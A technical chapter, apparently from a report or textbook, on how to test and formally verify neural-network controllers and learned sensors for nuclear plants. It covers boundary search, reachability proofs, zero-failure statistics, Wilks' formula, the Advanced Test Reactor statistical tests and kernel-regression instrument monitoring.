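Most tests in an evenly spread set are uninformative, since the plant either stays well inside its limits or breaks them by a wide margin. An engineer learns more from runs close to the boundary between the two. To find it, the engineer needs a score that says how nearly each run failed. If the protection system scrams the reactor at a steam generator level of 20%, a suitable margin for condition *d* is

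*g*(*d*) = min over *t* of level(*t*; *d*) − 20,

which is positive for a pass and negative for a failure.

The search is simple in one dimension. Suppose the controller copes with losing 20% of the feedwater flow but not with losing all of it. The engineer tests a 60% loss, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. Six runs narrow the interval containing the boundary to 1.25 percentage points, while a grid with that spacing would take 63 runs.

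With several dimensions, the engineer fits a statistical model to the margins found so far. For any untested condition, the model gives a predicted margin and an uncertainty, and a common rule is to run next the condition with the smallest value of

|predicted margin| ÷ uncertainty.

Suppose three candidates have predicted margins of 8, 3 and 0.5 points, with uncertainties of 2, 3 and 0.1 points respectively. Dividing each margin by its uncertainty gives scores of 4, 1 and 5. The search picks the second candidate because the model's prediction leaves the most doubt about whether it passes. The third is closer to the limit, but its predicted result is already nearly certain.

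Both searches can miss an isolated failure. Halving the interval assumes that the controller fails at every loss of flow beyond the boundary and at none below it. But a network might also fail in a narrow band around 35% and handle slightly smaller and larger losses well. The engineer should therefore keep perhaps a third of the budget for runs spread across the whole domain.

Testing the corners of the domain first, where every quantity is at one end of its range, takes little computation. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly comparison of programs that verify neural networks controlling simulated machines. One of the networks flew a simplified airplane with six uncertain starting velocities and angles. When all six were at their highest values, the airplane left its permitted range within seven control steps. Six quantities have only 64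 corners, so simple simulation could have found the fault in seconds.

Because this kind of search is designed to find failures, the share of its runs that fail does not indicate how often the controller would fail in service.

### How much of the domain one pass covers

A passing run can also show that nearby initial states pass if the engineer knows how fast the margin changes. Suppose that changing the initial power by 1 percentage point never changes the margin by more than *L* points. A run that passes with margin *m* then guarantees a pass at every initial power within *m* ÷ *L* percentage points of the tested one. For example, if *L* = 0.5, a run at 50% power that passes with a margin of 4 points guarantees a pass at any initial power from 42% to 58%.

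Finding *L* is the hard part. Nearby runs give only an estimate of it, because the margin may change faster somewhere between them. The result can also jump if a relief valve opens in one run and stays shut in the next.

#### Plant states and network activations

Some software teams measure coverage inside the network instead. Many networks use units that output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise, so each unit is either on or off. Neuron coverage is the share of units that at least one test has switched on.

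This is a weak measure of test quality. The feedwater network described earlier has only 128 units, in two layers of 64, and a handful of ordinary load changes might switch them all on without any off-normal event. The pattern of units that are on together contains more information, but 128 units allow up to 2¹²⁸ patterns. Most of these correspond to no real input, and the rest are hard to count.

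The one good use of patterns is to show engineers where to look for unexpected commands. While the pattern stays the same, a network of this type is a linear formula. If two tested inputs produce the same pattern, so does every input between them, and the network's commands for those inputs lie between the two tested commands, as they would with a conventional proportional controller. If the pattern changes between the two tested inputs, a command between them may fall outside that range.

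The plant can respond differently to identical commands. A pump that is about to fail may leave every measurement unchanged, so the network's activations stay the same even though the outcome changes. The owner should define test coverage in terms of plant conditions and use activation patterns only to suggest extra tests.

### Proving a whole region

Formal verification replaces individual test points with regions. Instead of running the network on one set of readings, a program computes limits on its output for every set of readings in a range. The simplest form treats the network alone:

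for every *x* in the region *X*, the command *f*(*x*) lies in the permitted set *Y*.

An owner might ask for a proof that the valve command never drops when the level drops and the other readings stay the same. That would rule out the earlier example network, which opened the valve to 60% at 4 points low and only 20% at 5 points low. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar set of problems from Collins Aerospace, in which verification programs check that a network's estimate of a component's remaining life moves in the right direction as its inputs change.

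A proof about the network alone does not show that the plant stays within its limits. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) explains that the specification for a neural network used as a feedback controller is defined over the states of a plant model. The program therefore has to pass a whole region of plant states through the controller and then the plant equations, over and over. This is reachability analysis, and the region computed at each step must contain every state the plant could be in.

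#### A worked example

Let *x* be the amount, in percentage points, by which reactor power exceeds its target. A much simplified reactor equation is

*x*new = 0.9*x* + *u*.

The factor 0.9 represents the reactor's own temperature feedback, which pulls power back towards the target, and *u* is the change that the control rods make in one step. The controller is a network with two units:

*h*₁ = max(0, *x*), *h*₂ = max(0, −*x*), *u* = −0.5*h*₁ + 0.5*h*₂.

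Suppose power starts between 2 and 4 points above the target, and the owner wants to prove that power stays within 5 points of the target.

The simplest method computes the lowest and highest value of each quantity separately. In the first step, *h*₁ lies between 2 and 4 and *h*₂ is 0, so *u* lies between −2 and −1. The term 0.9*x* lies between 1.8 and 3.6. Adding the lowest values and then the highest gives

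1.8 − 2 = −0.2 and 3.6 − 1 = 2.6.

The program feeds this new interval back into the network and repeats the calculation.

| Step | Computed range of *x* | True range of *x* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 to 4 | 2 to 4 |
| 1 | −0.20 to 2.60 | 0.80 to 1.60 |
| 2 | −1.48 to 2.44 | 0.32 to 0.64 |
| 3 | −2.55 to 2.94 | 0.13 to 0.26 |
| 4 | −3.76 to 3.92 | 0.05 to 0.10 |
| 5 | −5.35 to 5.41 | 0.02 to 0.04 |

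The true range shrinks by 60% at each step, but the computed range widens by 40% and crosses the 5-point limit at step 5. The proof therefore fails even though the controller is excellent.

The computed range widens because the method does not track how *u* depends on *x*. Its upper limit at step 1 combines the highest power, 4 points, with the weakest correction, −1, although the network always applies a correction of −2 at 4 points. Better programs keep the dependence as a formula. Here they would use *u* = −0.5*x* to get *x*new = 0.4*x*, which gives the true range exactly. In a real plant the equations are nonlinear and the formulas are only approximate, so some widening remains and accumulates.

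The program can also cut the starting region into pieces. In this example, using two pieces halves the width, which delays the failure by about two steps. But the number of pieces doubles with each plant quantity whose range is halved, so 12 quantities give 4,096 pieces, and the 22 quantities in the Framatome load-following model would give about 4.2 million.

#### Checking one step at a time

An engineer can avoid the accumulation by finding a certificate, a function *V* of the plant state that acts like height on a slope. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, set out the conditions:

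- *V* is never below some floor *γ*
- *V* is at most *β* in every starting state
- *V* is at least *α*, a number greater than *β*, in every unsafe state
- whenever *V* is at most *β* and the plant has not reached its goal, the next step lowers *V* by at least *ε*.

The plant starts at or below *β* and only descends, so it can't reach an unsafe state before the goal. It also can't descend below the floor, so it must reach the goal within about (*β* − *γ*) ÷ *ε* steps.

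For the reactor example, take *V* = |*x*|, with *β* = 4, *α* = 5 and *γ* = 0, and let the goal be a power within half a point of the target. Even the crude interval method can then prove the last condition with *ε* = 0.1, if the program splits the ranges from 0.5 to 4 and from −4 to −0.5 into five suitable pieces each. Each check covers a single step, so its error doesn't carry over to the next. The proof guarantees arrival within 40 steps, which is enough for the owner even though the true number is three.

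Finding *V* is the difficult part. Mandal and colleagues trained a second neural network to act as the certificate, used a verification program to search it for violations, added each violation to the training data and repeated the process until none remained.

### What current verification programs can handle

Programs that check a neural network by itself now work on large networks. The 2025 competition described by Kaulen and colleagues included an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and networks of up to 680,000 parameters that predict how to run an electric power grid within its voltage and line limits. The control problems were far smaller. One, which modelled a drone's motion with a small network instead of equations, had 275 parameters and six inputs.

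The competition awarded 10 points for a correct answer and deducted 150 for a wrong one, since a proof is meant to be relied on. One of the seven ranked programs, SobolBox, searches for violations by sampling, so its result that a property holds is only a confident guess. An owner should ask whether a claimed proof came from a program of this kind.

The 2026 comparison by Sasaki and colleagues is the most recent for controllers connected to a plant model. Four programs attempted 12 problems, none of them nuclear. The problems were the same as in 2025, and the set of solved problems hardly changed. No network had more than 1,000 units or five hidden layers, and no plant had more than 12 changing quantities.

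| Controlled system | Plant quantities | Result for the full starting region |
|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor drone | 12 | Two programs proved it, one in 33 seconds and one in 58 minutes; another failed |
| Airplane | 12 | Three programs found a violation |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | No program proved it |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | No program proved it |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle | 4 | Two programs proved it for both controllers |

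The programs often failed because the region of starting states was too large. JuliaReach could not prove the drone's behaviour for the full region but succeeded when each of the six uncertain quantities was limited to a hundredth of its original range, which leaves one trillionth of the original volume. CORA completed the proof for the pole-balancing problem with each range cut to 40% of its original size, which leaves about 2.6% of the volume. An owner who reads only that a program "verified" a controller should ask which starting states the proof covered.

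As in the reactor example, CORA's simulated runs on the docking problem looked stable while its computed region grew out of control. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty mainly to the problem's speed limit, which varies nonlinearly with distance. Acceptance limits in a nuclear plant can also be nonlinear. DNBR, for example, depends on power, flow, pressure and temperature together.

#### Making the controller easier to verify

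How engineers train a controller affects how easily they can verify it. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the robot's controller after ordinary training, but 2.3 seconds after training on sets of uncertain states instead of single points. Developers of a reactor controller could train this way from the start, since nobody has yet invested in a network they would have to discard.

To make the spacecraft controller easier to verify, Mandal and colleagues cut its two hidden layers from 256 units each to 20 and trained it from starting distances of up to 5 metres instead of 150. Even then, three ways of tracking regions of states failed. Forward tracking did not find a sequence of regions that ended inside the docking area. Tracking backward from the goal failed because it was difficult to compute a large enough earlier region. Dividing the states into a grid left loops, so the method could not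 rule out the spacecraft circling forever. Another method proved, across 71 subregions, that the distance or the speed always decreases within 12 steps, but this is not enough to prove docking. The certificate approach proved both safety and arrival.

Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, changed the type of controller instead. Their controller divides the plant states into cells and gives one fixed command throughout each cell, so the verification program never has to approximate the network. For each cell, the program computes every state that the plant could reach in the next step, splits the result along the cell edges and repeats. They verified three controllers on the docking problem, over a region larger than the competition's and for more than 850 steps. Each controller took between 15 minutes and just over an hour,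 including repairs.

Kresse and colleagues also show why checking a region can matter more than checking a set of points. A controller for a simulated car had no unsafe run in 1,000 random trials, but the reachability program found a possible collision after three steps. The team repaired the controller in 42 seconds by changing the command in 39 cells, some of which the random trials had almost never visited. The danger there may have been real but rare, or it may have come from the program's loose bounds, and the team could not tell which. For a nuclear owner, changing 39 cells to remove that doubt would be worthwhile, provided that the repaired controller still does its job.

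The repair method works backwards from a failure, because the command that caused it may have come several steps earlier. For example, a car that is already too close to an obstacle and moving too fast will hit it whatever command it receives. In a test with cars following one another, knowing in advance which states are beyond recovery cut the repair time from 163 seconds to 3. The Framatome team did not have the equivalent set of states for its core model, and for some general classes of system no algorithm can compute such a set exactly.

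#### The distance to a full plant model

None of these programs handled anything close to a full plant model. A system code such as RELAP5-3D divides the plant into many volumes and computes several quantities in each. A model with 200 volumes and six quantities per volume would have 1,200 changing quantities, a hundred times the largest number in the 2026 comparison. Such a code also looks up values in tables, switches between flow regimes and repeatedly solves equations numerically, whereas the verification programs are designed for a short set of equations.

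The length of plant transients is another obstacle. The drone proof covered 50 control steps, and the docking proof by Kresse and colleagues covered about 850. A 20-minute steam generator transient with one command per second has 1,200 steps. A 48-hour xenon transient has 172,800 at the same rate, though it would have fewer if the controller acted less often.

An owner can still use proofs on smaller questions. A program can check the network alone for commands that move in the wrong direction or exceed a limit. A model of one steam generator with five or six quantities is small enough for current programs, although the behaviour of boiling water may make it harder to verify than a model of a drone. The owner would then rely on simulation for the steam generator's interaction with the rest of the plant.

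### Does a proof about a model say anything about the plant?

However, a proof holds only for the equations in it. If the equations leave out how steam bubbles collapse in a steam generator, the proof does not cover the behaviour that trips the plant. Even a small change in the model can change the result. In the 2026 comparison, three programs proved that a neural network controller for a single pendulum worked when it updated its command every 0.05 seconds. A fourth program treated the same controller, on the same pendulum, as acting continuously and found a starting state from which it failed.

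The usual reply is to include the model's error in the proof. In the reactor example, the engineer can write

*x*new = 0.9*x* + *u* + *w*, with |*w*| ≤ *W*,

where *w* stands for everything that the equation gets wrong in one step. With the network's command, this becomes *x*new = 0.4*x* + *w*. If power is within 5 points of the target now, it is still within 5 points after the next step as long as

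0.4 × 5 + *W* ≤ 5,

so the proof holds for every *W* up to 3 points. That covers a large family of reactors. If the true factor were 1.1 instead of 0.9, for example, the error would be 0.2*x*, or at most 1 point. A faulty power reading fits as well, because a reading that is wrong by *v* points changes the command by 0.5*v*, so the proof alone tolerates a reading error of up to 6 points.

The reply is good, but a larger *W* widens the computed region at every step, and a program that barely succeeds without it may fail. The unicycle problem in the 2026 comparison includes an error term of this kind, but its limit is only 0.0001. An owner would need a far larger allowance for a steam generator during a feedwater disturbance.

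Simulator tests depend on the plant model just as much as proofs do, and a passing run does not show how wrong the model could be before the result changed. A proof with an error term gives the owner that limit, *W*. The owner then has to show that the real error stays below *W* in off-normal states, where measurements from operating plants are scarcest.

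## How much confidence the tests give

A coverage figure shows which conditions the tests reached, but not how often the controller will fail in service. To estimate the failure rate, the owner needs tests drawn at random from the conditions the controller will meet, and a rule for turning the number of passes into an upper bound on the probability of failure.

### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a controller fails a randomly chosen test with probability *p*. It then passes *n* independent tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which shrinks as *n* grows. If all *n* tests pass, the engineer can exclude every failure probability above *p* with confidence *C* once (1 − *p*)ⁿ is no larger than 1 − *C*. Taking logarithms gives

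*n* ≥ ln(1 − *C*) ÷ ln(1 − *p*).

| Failure probability to exclude | Tests needed at 95% confidence, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 59 |
| 0.01 | 299 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 |

For small *p*, the answer is close to 3 ÷ *p*, so a limit ten times lower takes ten times as many tests.

The 95% describes how hard the test is to pass. A controller that fails one time in 20 would pass 59 tests in a row about 4.8% of the time. The probability that *p* is below 0.05 also depends on what the engineer believed about the controller before testing it, so it is not necessarily 95%.

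If one test fails, ruling out a failure probability of 0.001 with 95% confidence takes about 4,740 tests instead of 2,995. The engineer has to decide before starting how many failures to allow. If the developers retrain the controller after a failure, they have to restart the count from zero, because the earlier tests were of a different controller.

### The 59 runs of accident analysis

Nuclear analysts already use the figure of 59, but for another purpose. In a realistic analysis of a loss of coolant, they don't know the exact starting conditions or error in the physics program's heat-transfer formulas. They draw a value for each uncertain input at random, run the program, and record the peak cladding temperature. After 59 runs, they compare the highest of these temperatures with the limit.

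The reasoning, known as Wilks' formula, is another form of the zero-failure rule. Each run has a 95% chance of falling below the 95th percentile of all possible results, so the chance that all 59 do is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. The highest of the 59 therefore lies above the 95th percentile with slightly more than 95% confidence. This fits the criterion described in *A More Realistic Uncertainty Analysis Approach for the LOCA Safety Criterion* (Kloos and Pointner, 2016), that the cladding must stay at or below 1,200 °C with at least 95% probability.

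The method became popular because it needs few runs. According to *Non-Parametric Order Statistics*, full random simulation took too many runs to be practical with the complex programs used for loss-of-coolant analysis, at least historically. However, the method gives pessimistic estimates. In *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, Hallee and Metzroth (2017) tested it on a distribution whose true 95th percentile was 1.645 and got 2.313, about 41% too high.

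Analysts still argue about the details. Martin and Nutt (2011), in *Perspectives on the application of order-statistics in best-estimate plus uncertainty nuclear safety*, trace the debate to two questions: what number counts as a "high level of probability" in the federal rule, and how to treat several outputs at once. The answer to the second can double the number of runs. An analyst who wants upper bounds on cladding temperature, oxidation and hydrogen that hold simultaneously needs 124 runs under the usual extension of the formula, but 59 passing runs are enough if the only question is whether a run meets all three limits.

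The 59 runs show the spread of one computed result, for one accident, under the input uncertainties the analyst assumed. They all use the same physics program, so they can't reveal errors in it beyond the uncertainties the analyst included. They also don't set a standard for controllers, because a 5% allowance may be reasonable for a pipe break that will probably never happen, but a controller that fails in 5% of weekly load changes would fail two or three times a year.

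### What the Framatome runs support

In the Framatome load-following tests, three of the four networks caused no breach of the axial offset limit in 1,000 runs of 48 hours when they only supplied the optimiser's starting guess. By the rule, the breach probability for each of the three could still be as high as about 0.3% per run. A year of continuous load-following contains 182.5 such runs, so each network could still cause up to about 0.55 breaches a year, or one every 22 months.

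The best network acting alone had breaches in 2.2% of runs. At that rate, it would cause about four breaches a year, with a 95% upper limit closer to six.

These figures assume that the tests were independent. The 1,000 demand patterns probably were, because they came from a random generator. But 1,000 runs made by repeating each of 50 turbine trips 20 times, with slightly different sensor noise, may provide little more evidence than 50 independent tests. Fifty passes exclude only failure probabilities above 5.8%. The formula also doesn't apply to a pairwise test list, because such a list doesn't sample conditions in proportion to how often the plant will meet them.

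The rule also assumes that conditions in service match those in the tests. When the Framatome team added sudden reversals of demand, the share of runs in which a network alone stayed within the limit fell to about a quarter at best. Beja-Battais and colleagues also point out that their benchmark varies xenon and demand but not the structure of the system. A replaced valve or a new fuel design could change that structure, and the owner would then have to show that the earlier test results still apply.

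### Ten thousand tests at the Advanced Test Reactor

The Advanced Test Reactor, a 250-megawatt research reactor at Idaho National Laboratory, has six experimental loops in which pressurised water flows past samples of fuel and other materials. *Development of A Statistical Testing Approach for Quantifying Safety-Related Digital System* (Chu, Varuttamaseni and colleagues, 2017) describes tests of the digital system that runs one of these loops. Brookhaven National Laboratory designed the tests and Idaho ran them. The system controls flow, temperature and pressure, and signals the reactor to shut down when one of them passes a limit. Its software is conventional, but the method does not require conventional software.

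The team tested only the shutdown signal and took its test scenarios from the reactor's probabilistic risk assessment. This is a model that lists the combinations of equipment failures that can lead to an accident and estimates how often each will occur.

1. The team listed the 200 most frequent combinations of failures that could start a power rise from this loop. Together they made up about 99% of the total frequency.
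2. A program drew 10,000 times from the list, choosing each combination in proportion to its frequency.
3. The program then drew the details. After a loss of cooling, for example, heat removal could fall to zero over any period up to 1,670 seconds.
4. The team simulated each case with RELAP5, which produced 14 sensor signals every tenth of a second.
5. A test computer turned the signals into electrical currents, fed them to the control system's real hardware and software, and recorded when the system signalled a shutdown.

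A test passed if the signal came no earlier than the first reading beyond a limit and no later than half a second after three such readings in a row.

The first 10,000 tests gave 27 late signals, 964 early ones and one apparent failure to signal. The team then removed some artificial noise from the inputs, recalibrated the equipment and ran all 10,000 again, which gave 45 late signals and 16 early ones. After the team corrected for small errors in the modules that convert the currents, no signals were late and four were early, by at most 0.2 seconds. The team recorded the result as 10,000 tests with no failures.

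#### What the result supports

Chu and colleagues treated every failure probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely before the tests. After *n* passes, the average of the remaining possibilities is

1 ÷ (*n* + 2),

or about 1 in 10,000, which matches the system's reliability goal. But an average is a weaker claim than a 95% limit. The limit from the same tests is about 3 in 10,000, and the probability that the system meets its goal is only about 63%. To show that with 95% confidence, the team would have needed nearly 30,000 passes.

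The estimate also depends on what counts as a failure. Counting the 45 late signals raises it to 4.6 in 1,000, 46 times higher. Chu and colleagues had a good reason to leave them out, because the half-second criterion was stricter than the system's own design requirement.

The missing signal is harder to dismiss. Idaho repeated that test about 100 times without reproducing the failure, and the team blamed the test setup, which had differed slightly for that group of tests. That explanation is plausible, but the control system and the test computer ran on separate clocks, so a rare fault that depends on exact timing might also explain the failure. If a fault occurs in 1% of attempts, there is about a 37% chance that 100 repeats would not show it.

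The two accounts also differ on what the tests covered. Chu and colleagues say the tests covered hardware and software together because the team used the real equipment. The NRC's *Certification of the Minutes of the Meeting of the ACRS Subcommittee* (2015), which records an earlier discussion by the agency's independent safety advisers, states that the tests did not consider failures of the underlying hardware or operating system. Both can be partly right. The hardware was present, but 10,000 tests on one set of equipment give little information about parts that wear out over years.

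Every test started from full power, and the team left out pipe breaks so fast that the system could not have responded in time. The simulator computed all the signals in advance, so the tests were open-loop. That is adequate for a shutdown signal, because only its timing matters, but a learned controller would need the same number of runs in closed loop. Real hardware can't run faster than the plant, so running 29,956 steam generator transients of 20 minutes each on it would take 416 days.

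### Sampling rare accidents

When scenarios are drawn in proportion to their frequency, most tests cover common events. At the Advanced Test Reactor, the failure of one cooling pump accounted for 54% of the total frequency and a pipe break in the loop for about 0.1%. On average, 10,000 draws would include only about 11 pipe breaks. Passing all 11 would still allow a failure probability of up to 24% for that accident, although the upper limit across all scenarios is 0.03%. The team simulated some other failures, such as the loss of the pressuriser's heaters, as if they were pipe breaks, which adds some tests of that accident.

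Weighted sampling draws the rare events more often and corrects for it afterwards. If event *i* has a true share *f*ᵢ of all demands and the engineer draws it with probability *q*ᵢ, each result for that event gets the weight

*w*ᵢ = *f*ᵢ ÷ *q*ᵢ,

and the estimated failure probability is the sum of the weights of the failed tests, divided by the number of tests.

Suppose pump failures make up 99.9% of demands and pipe breaks 0.1%, and the engineer runs 5,000 tests of each. A pipe break then has a weight of 0.001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.002. If 50 of the pipe breaks fail and every pump failure passes, the estimate is

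50 × 0.002 ÷ 10,000 = 0.00001.

Without the weights, the engineer would report 50 failures in 10,000 tests, or 0.5%, which is 500 times too high.

The method shifts uncertainty from rare events to common ones more than it reduces it. With 5,000 passes for each event, the limit for pipe breaks would fall to 0.06%, but the limit for pump failures, which contributes most to the total, would be twice what 10,000 tests could give. That trade is worth accepting when the rare event is much more harmful than the common one, as is often the case for accidents in Chapter 15.

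#### Errors in the assumed frequencies

The overall failure probability is the sum over all events of

*f*ᵢ × (probability of failure in event *i*),

so an error in *f*ᵢ carries straight through to the result. If pipe breaks in the example were really 1% of demands, the estimate would rise tenfold, to 0.0001. The engineer can make this correction without running anything again, provided that the test record keeps the events separate.

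A larger error can go unnoticed when every test passes. Suppose 11 of the tests simulated pipe breaks and all passed, but pipe breaks turn out to be 10% of demands instead of 0.1%. The probability of failure in a pipe break could still be 24%, which would contribute 2.4% to the total failure probability, or 80 times the 0.03% that the engineer reported.

Chu and colleagues had to guess what share of the simulations some faults should get. Their risk model attributed about 97% of pipe blockages to a single strainer, but they divided the simulated blockages equally among three places. Each of the other two places therefore appeared about 25 times too often, and the strainer about a third as often as it should have. They also simulated pumps seizing about as often as pumps losing power and coasting down, though they noted that coasting down is much more common. There were no failures to reweight,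 but a single failure at one of the over-represented places would have needed a weight of about 0.04.

Weighting the test results cannot correct for events that the engineer never samples. The 200 combinations left out about 1% of the total frequency, which is 100 times the reliability goal. If the system failed in every omitted case, its failure probability would be about 1% even if it passed every test. That is very unlikely here, because the 200 combinations are built from only 44 basic failures and the omitted ones probably produce similar signals. An owner has less reason to rule it out for a neural network, which may respond quite differently to a slightly different signal.

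### Whether software has a failure probability

Some engineers reject the whole calculation. It makes sense to ask how likely a pump is to fail today because pumps wear out, but software doesn't, and it does the same thing every time it receives the same inputs in the same internal state. On this view, a program either contains a fault or it doesn't, and a figure such as 1 in 10,000 describes nothing in it. Several of the advisers at the NRC meeting raised this objection to the agency's definition of a software failure.

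The NRC had asked Brookhaven to convene a panel of specialists on the question in 2008. The panel accepted that software failure is "basically a deterministic process" but concluded that failure rates and probabilities are still meaningful. It reasoned that nobody knows all the variables that determine whether a fault will cause a failure. The inputs from the plant vary by chance, and the software fails when they trigger a fault. The probability of failure therefore depends on both the software and its conditions of use, so the same program can have a different failure probability in a pipe break than in a pump failure.

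The panel's answer seems right, and it fits a frozen neural network well. If the network gives a bad command in some small region of plant states, the probability of failure is the probability that the plant enters that region. So a supplier can't quote a single failure probability for the network that holds at every plant.

The advisers' second objection, which matters more for controllers, was that software can take a wrong action as well as fail to take a right one. The tests at the Advanced Test Reactor were designed to measure only how often the system failed to signal when it should. For a feedwater controller, a wrong action is the main danger, and it can happen at any time, without any demand from the plant. The engineer would therefore have to count failures per year of operation rather than per demand. The 1,000 Framatome runs amount to about 5.5 simulated years.

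There was less disagreement about how to use the figures. NRC staff told the meeting that a reliability estimate can give insights but is not enough for a finding of "reasonable assurance", the standard for a licence. Charles Brown, one of the advisers, wanted safety systems to meet design principles such as redundancy, independence and simplicity, and the staff agreed that no probability could replace these. An international working group, whose results the NRC summarised, generally agreed that risk models need to account for software failures and that data on such failures are scarce.

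#### Going beyond what tests can show

Testing alone soon becomes impractical for a protection system. STUK, the Finnish nuclear regulator, cites a national requirement that the probability of a failed scram be below 1 in 100,000 per demand "with a good confidence". Showing this at 95% confidence would take about 300,000 passes under the zero-failure rule.

An owner can reach a lower figure by combining two kinds of evidence. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* separates the chance of failure in the system itself, which nobody is likely to know, from the probability that an assessor can justify from the evidence. The approach uses two channels, either of which can shut the reactor down. Channel A may be complex, and the engineer tests it. Channel B is so simple that it may contain no fault at all. Then

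probability that both fail ≤ *p*(A fails on a random demand) × *p*(B contains a fault).

If the value for channel A is 0.001 and the value for channel B is 0.01, their product is 1 in 100,000. About 3,000 passing tests can support the value for channel A, but the value for channel B has to come from inspection and proof.

This arrangement would suit a learned shutdown function paired with a simple conventional one. The 0.01 is the weak point, because no experiment measures the probability that a design is free of faults. The assessor's doubts about the two channels may also be linked. If the engineers misread the safety analysis and gave both channels the wrong pressure limit, channel A would pass all its tests against that limit, and the proof for channel B would also succeed.

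## Testing learned sensors

A controller or protection system responds only to the values it receives, some of which may come from a learned sensor. The accuracy and speed required of that sensor depend on how the plant uses its estimate.

### Three uses

An owner can use a learned sensor to check an instrument, to replace one that has failed, or to estimate a quantity that no instrument measures.

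| Use | Effect of a wrong estimate on a controller | Effect on the protection system |
|---|---|---|
| Checking an instrument | Staff may leave a drifting instrument in service, and the controller goes on using it | A drifting channel may signal a shutdown late |
| Replacing a failed instrument | The controller holds the plant away from its setpoint while the reading looks normal | The shutdown comes late, needlessly or not at all |
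| Estimating an unmeasured quantity | The controller may run the plant closer to a limit than anyone realises | The same, with no second reading to expose the error |

A learned sensor's errors matter least when it only checks a real instrument, because the instrument still supplies the reading. A false alarm leads to an unnecessary calibration. A missed drift matters more if the owner relies on the check to postpone manual calibration.

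When a learned sensor replaces a physical one, its errors directly affect the plant. If it overestimates the steam generator level by 5 percentage points, the feedwater controller will hold the true level 5 points below its setpoint. That was the lowest starting level the applicant had analysed in the earlier loss-of-feedwater example.

In a protection system, substituting an estimate for a failed sensor's reading can be worse than having no reading. Suppose a plant scrams when two of its four level channels read below 20%. Channel D has failed, and the owner substitutes the average of the other three. The true level then falls to 18% while channels A and B stick at 50%. The substitute reads 39%, so only channel C is below 20% and the reactor keeps running. Plants commonly set a failed channel to its tripped state instead, in which case channel C's low reading would have been enough to scram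 the reactor.

Estimates of unmeasured quantities are the hardest to test. The Framatome networks, for example, needed the amount of xenon in each layer of the core. An engineer can measure the error of a xenon estimate in a simulator, but a plant in service has no xenon reading to compare it with.

### Averaging similar past states

Auto-associative kernel regression, an established method, compares the present readings with stored plant states and averages the most similar states. University of Tennessee researchers describe it in the third volume (2008) of the NRC's *Technical Review of On-Line Monitoring Techniques for Performance Assessment* (NUREG/CR-6895). Let *x*ⱼ be the present reading of signal *j*, and *X*ᵢⱼ its value in stored state *i*.

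1. The program computes the squared distance from the present readings to each stored state:

*d*ᵢ² = sum over *j* of (*X*ᵢⱼ − *x*ⱼ)².

2. It turns each distance into a weight, which is large for similar states and small for different ones:

*w*ᵢ = exp(−*d*ᵢ² ÷ 2*h*²).

3. It estimates each signal as the weighted average of the stored values:

estimate of signal *j* = (sum over *i* of *w*ᵢ*X*ᵢⱼ) ÷ (sum over *i* of *w*ᵢ).

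The engineer chooses the bandwidth *h*, which sets how close a stored state must be to count as similar. Engineers usually rescale the signals first so that none dominates the distance.

In a small example, the signals are reactor power, steam flow and feedwater flow, each as a percentage of its full-power value. The true value of all three is 90%, but the feedwater meter reads 96%. With *h* = 5, the calculation is as follows.

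| Stored state (power, steam flow, feedwater flow) | Squared distance | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 80, 80, 80 | 456 | 0.0001 |
| 90, 90, 90 | 36 | 0.487 |
| 100, 100, 100 | 216 | 0.013 |

The weighted average is 90.3% for every signal. The feedwater reading differs from its estimate by 5.7 points, while the other two readings differ from theirs by 0.3, so the program correctly singles out the feedwater meter.

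A real model needs many more states than the example. If all three signals were truly at 93%, the example model would estimate 90.8%, and three healthy instruments would appear to read 2.2 points high. The NRC's case studies used between ten and 15,000 stored states. According to the first volume (2006) of the NRC's *Technical Review*, the Multivariate State Estimation Technique, a widely used commercial method, is also a form of kernel regression.

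### How one fault spreads to other estimates

The faulty feedwater reading raised all three estimates slightly, because it made the 100% state look more similar to the present one. A wider bandwidth raises them further. With *h* = 10, the estimates are 91.9%, so the feedwater meter appears only 4.1 points high, although its error is 6 points, and the two healthy instruments appear 1.9 points low.

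An alarm limit of 5 points would catch the bad meter only with the narrow bandwidth. A limit of 1.5 points would catch it with either bandwidth, but with the wide bandwidth it would also flag the two healthy instruments.

The NRC review measures this with two ratios. Auto-sensitivity is the change in a signal's own estimate divided by the size of the fault in that signal. Cross-sensitivity, or spillover, is the change in another signal's estimate divided by the size of the same fault. In the example both are about 0.04 with the narrow bandwidth and 0.31 with the wide one. If the auto-sensitivity is *S*, then

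visible difference = (1 − *S*) × fault.

At *S* = 1 the estimate follows the fault exactly, so the program can never detect it. A model that copied its inputs would have this defect but would still score perfectly on data from healthy sensors. Besides measuring accuracy, the tester therefore has to add an artificial drift to each input in turn and record how every estimate responds.

Spillover affects simple methods too. If one of three redundant instruments reads 6 points high, their plain average rises by 2 points. EPRI's Instrumentation and Calibration Monitoring Program reduces the problem by weighting each reading according to how many of the other instruments it agrees with, so a reading that agrees with none gets no weight. Leaving a signal out of the model that estimates it brings its auto-sensitivity to zero, but faults in the other inputs still affect the estimate.

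If a controller takes all its inputs from one such model, a single bad meter can shift every input, and the model can't supply the independent measurement that a runtime monitor needs.

### Why an accident can look like a sensor fault

The estimate is a weighted average of the stored values, with positive weights, so it can never fall outside their range. Suppose the stored states come from normal operation, with steam generator levels between 45% and 55%. If a loss of feedwater then lowers the true level to 20%, the estimate will still be at least 45%, even though every instrument reads correctly.

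A program that only checks instruments will then report a 25-point fault in a healthy instrument, which is a nuisance. But if the program's estimate has replaced the instrument's reading, a scram set to trigger at 20% will never happen.

The property that causes this failure also makes the method useful, because when a meter drifts to 20%, the engineer wants the estimate to stay near 50%. The other signals may help distinguish a drift from an accident, but only if the stored data include states in which those signals move together as they would in that accident. Most of those states would have to come from a simulator.

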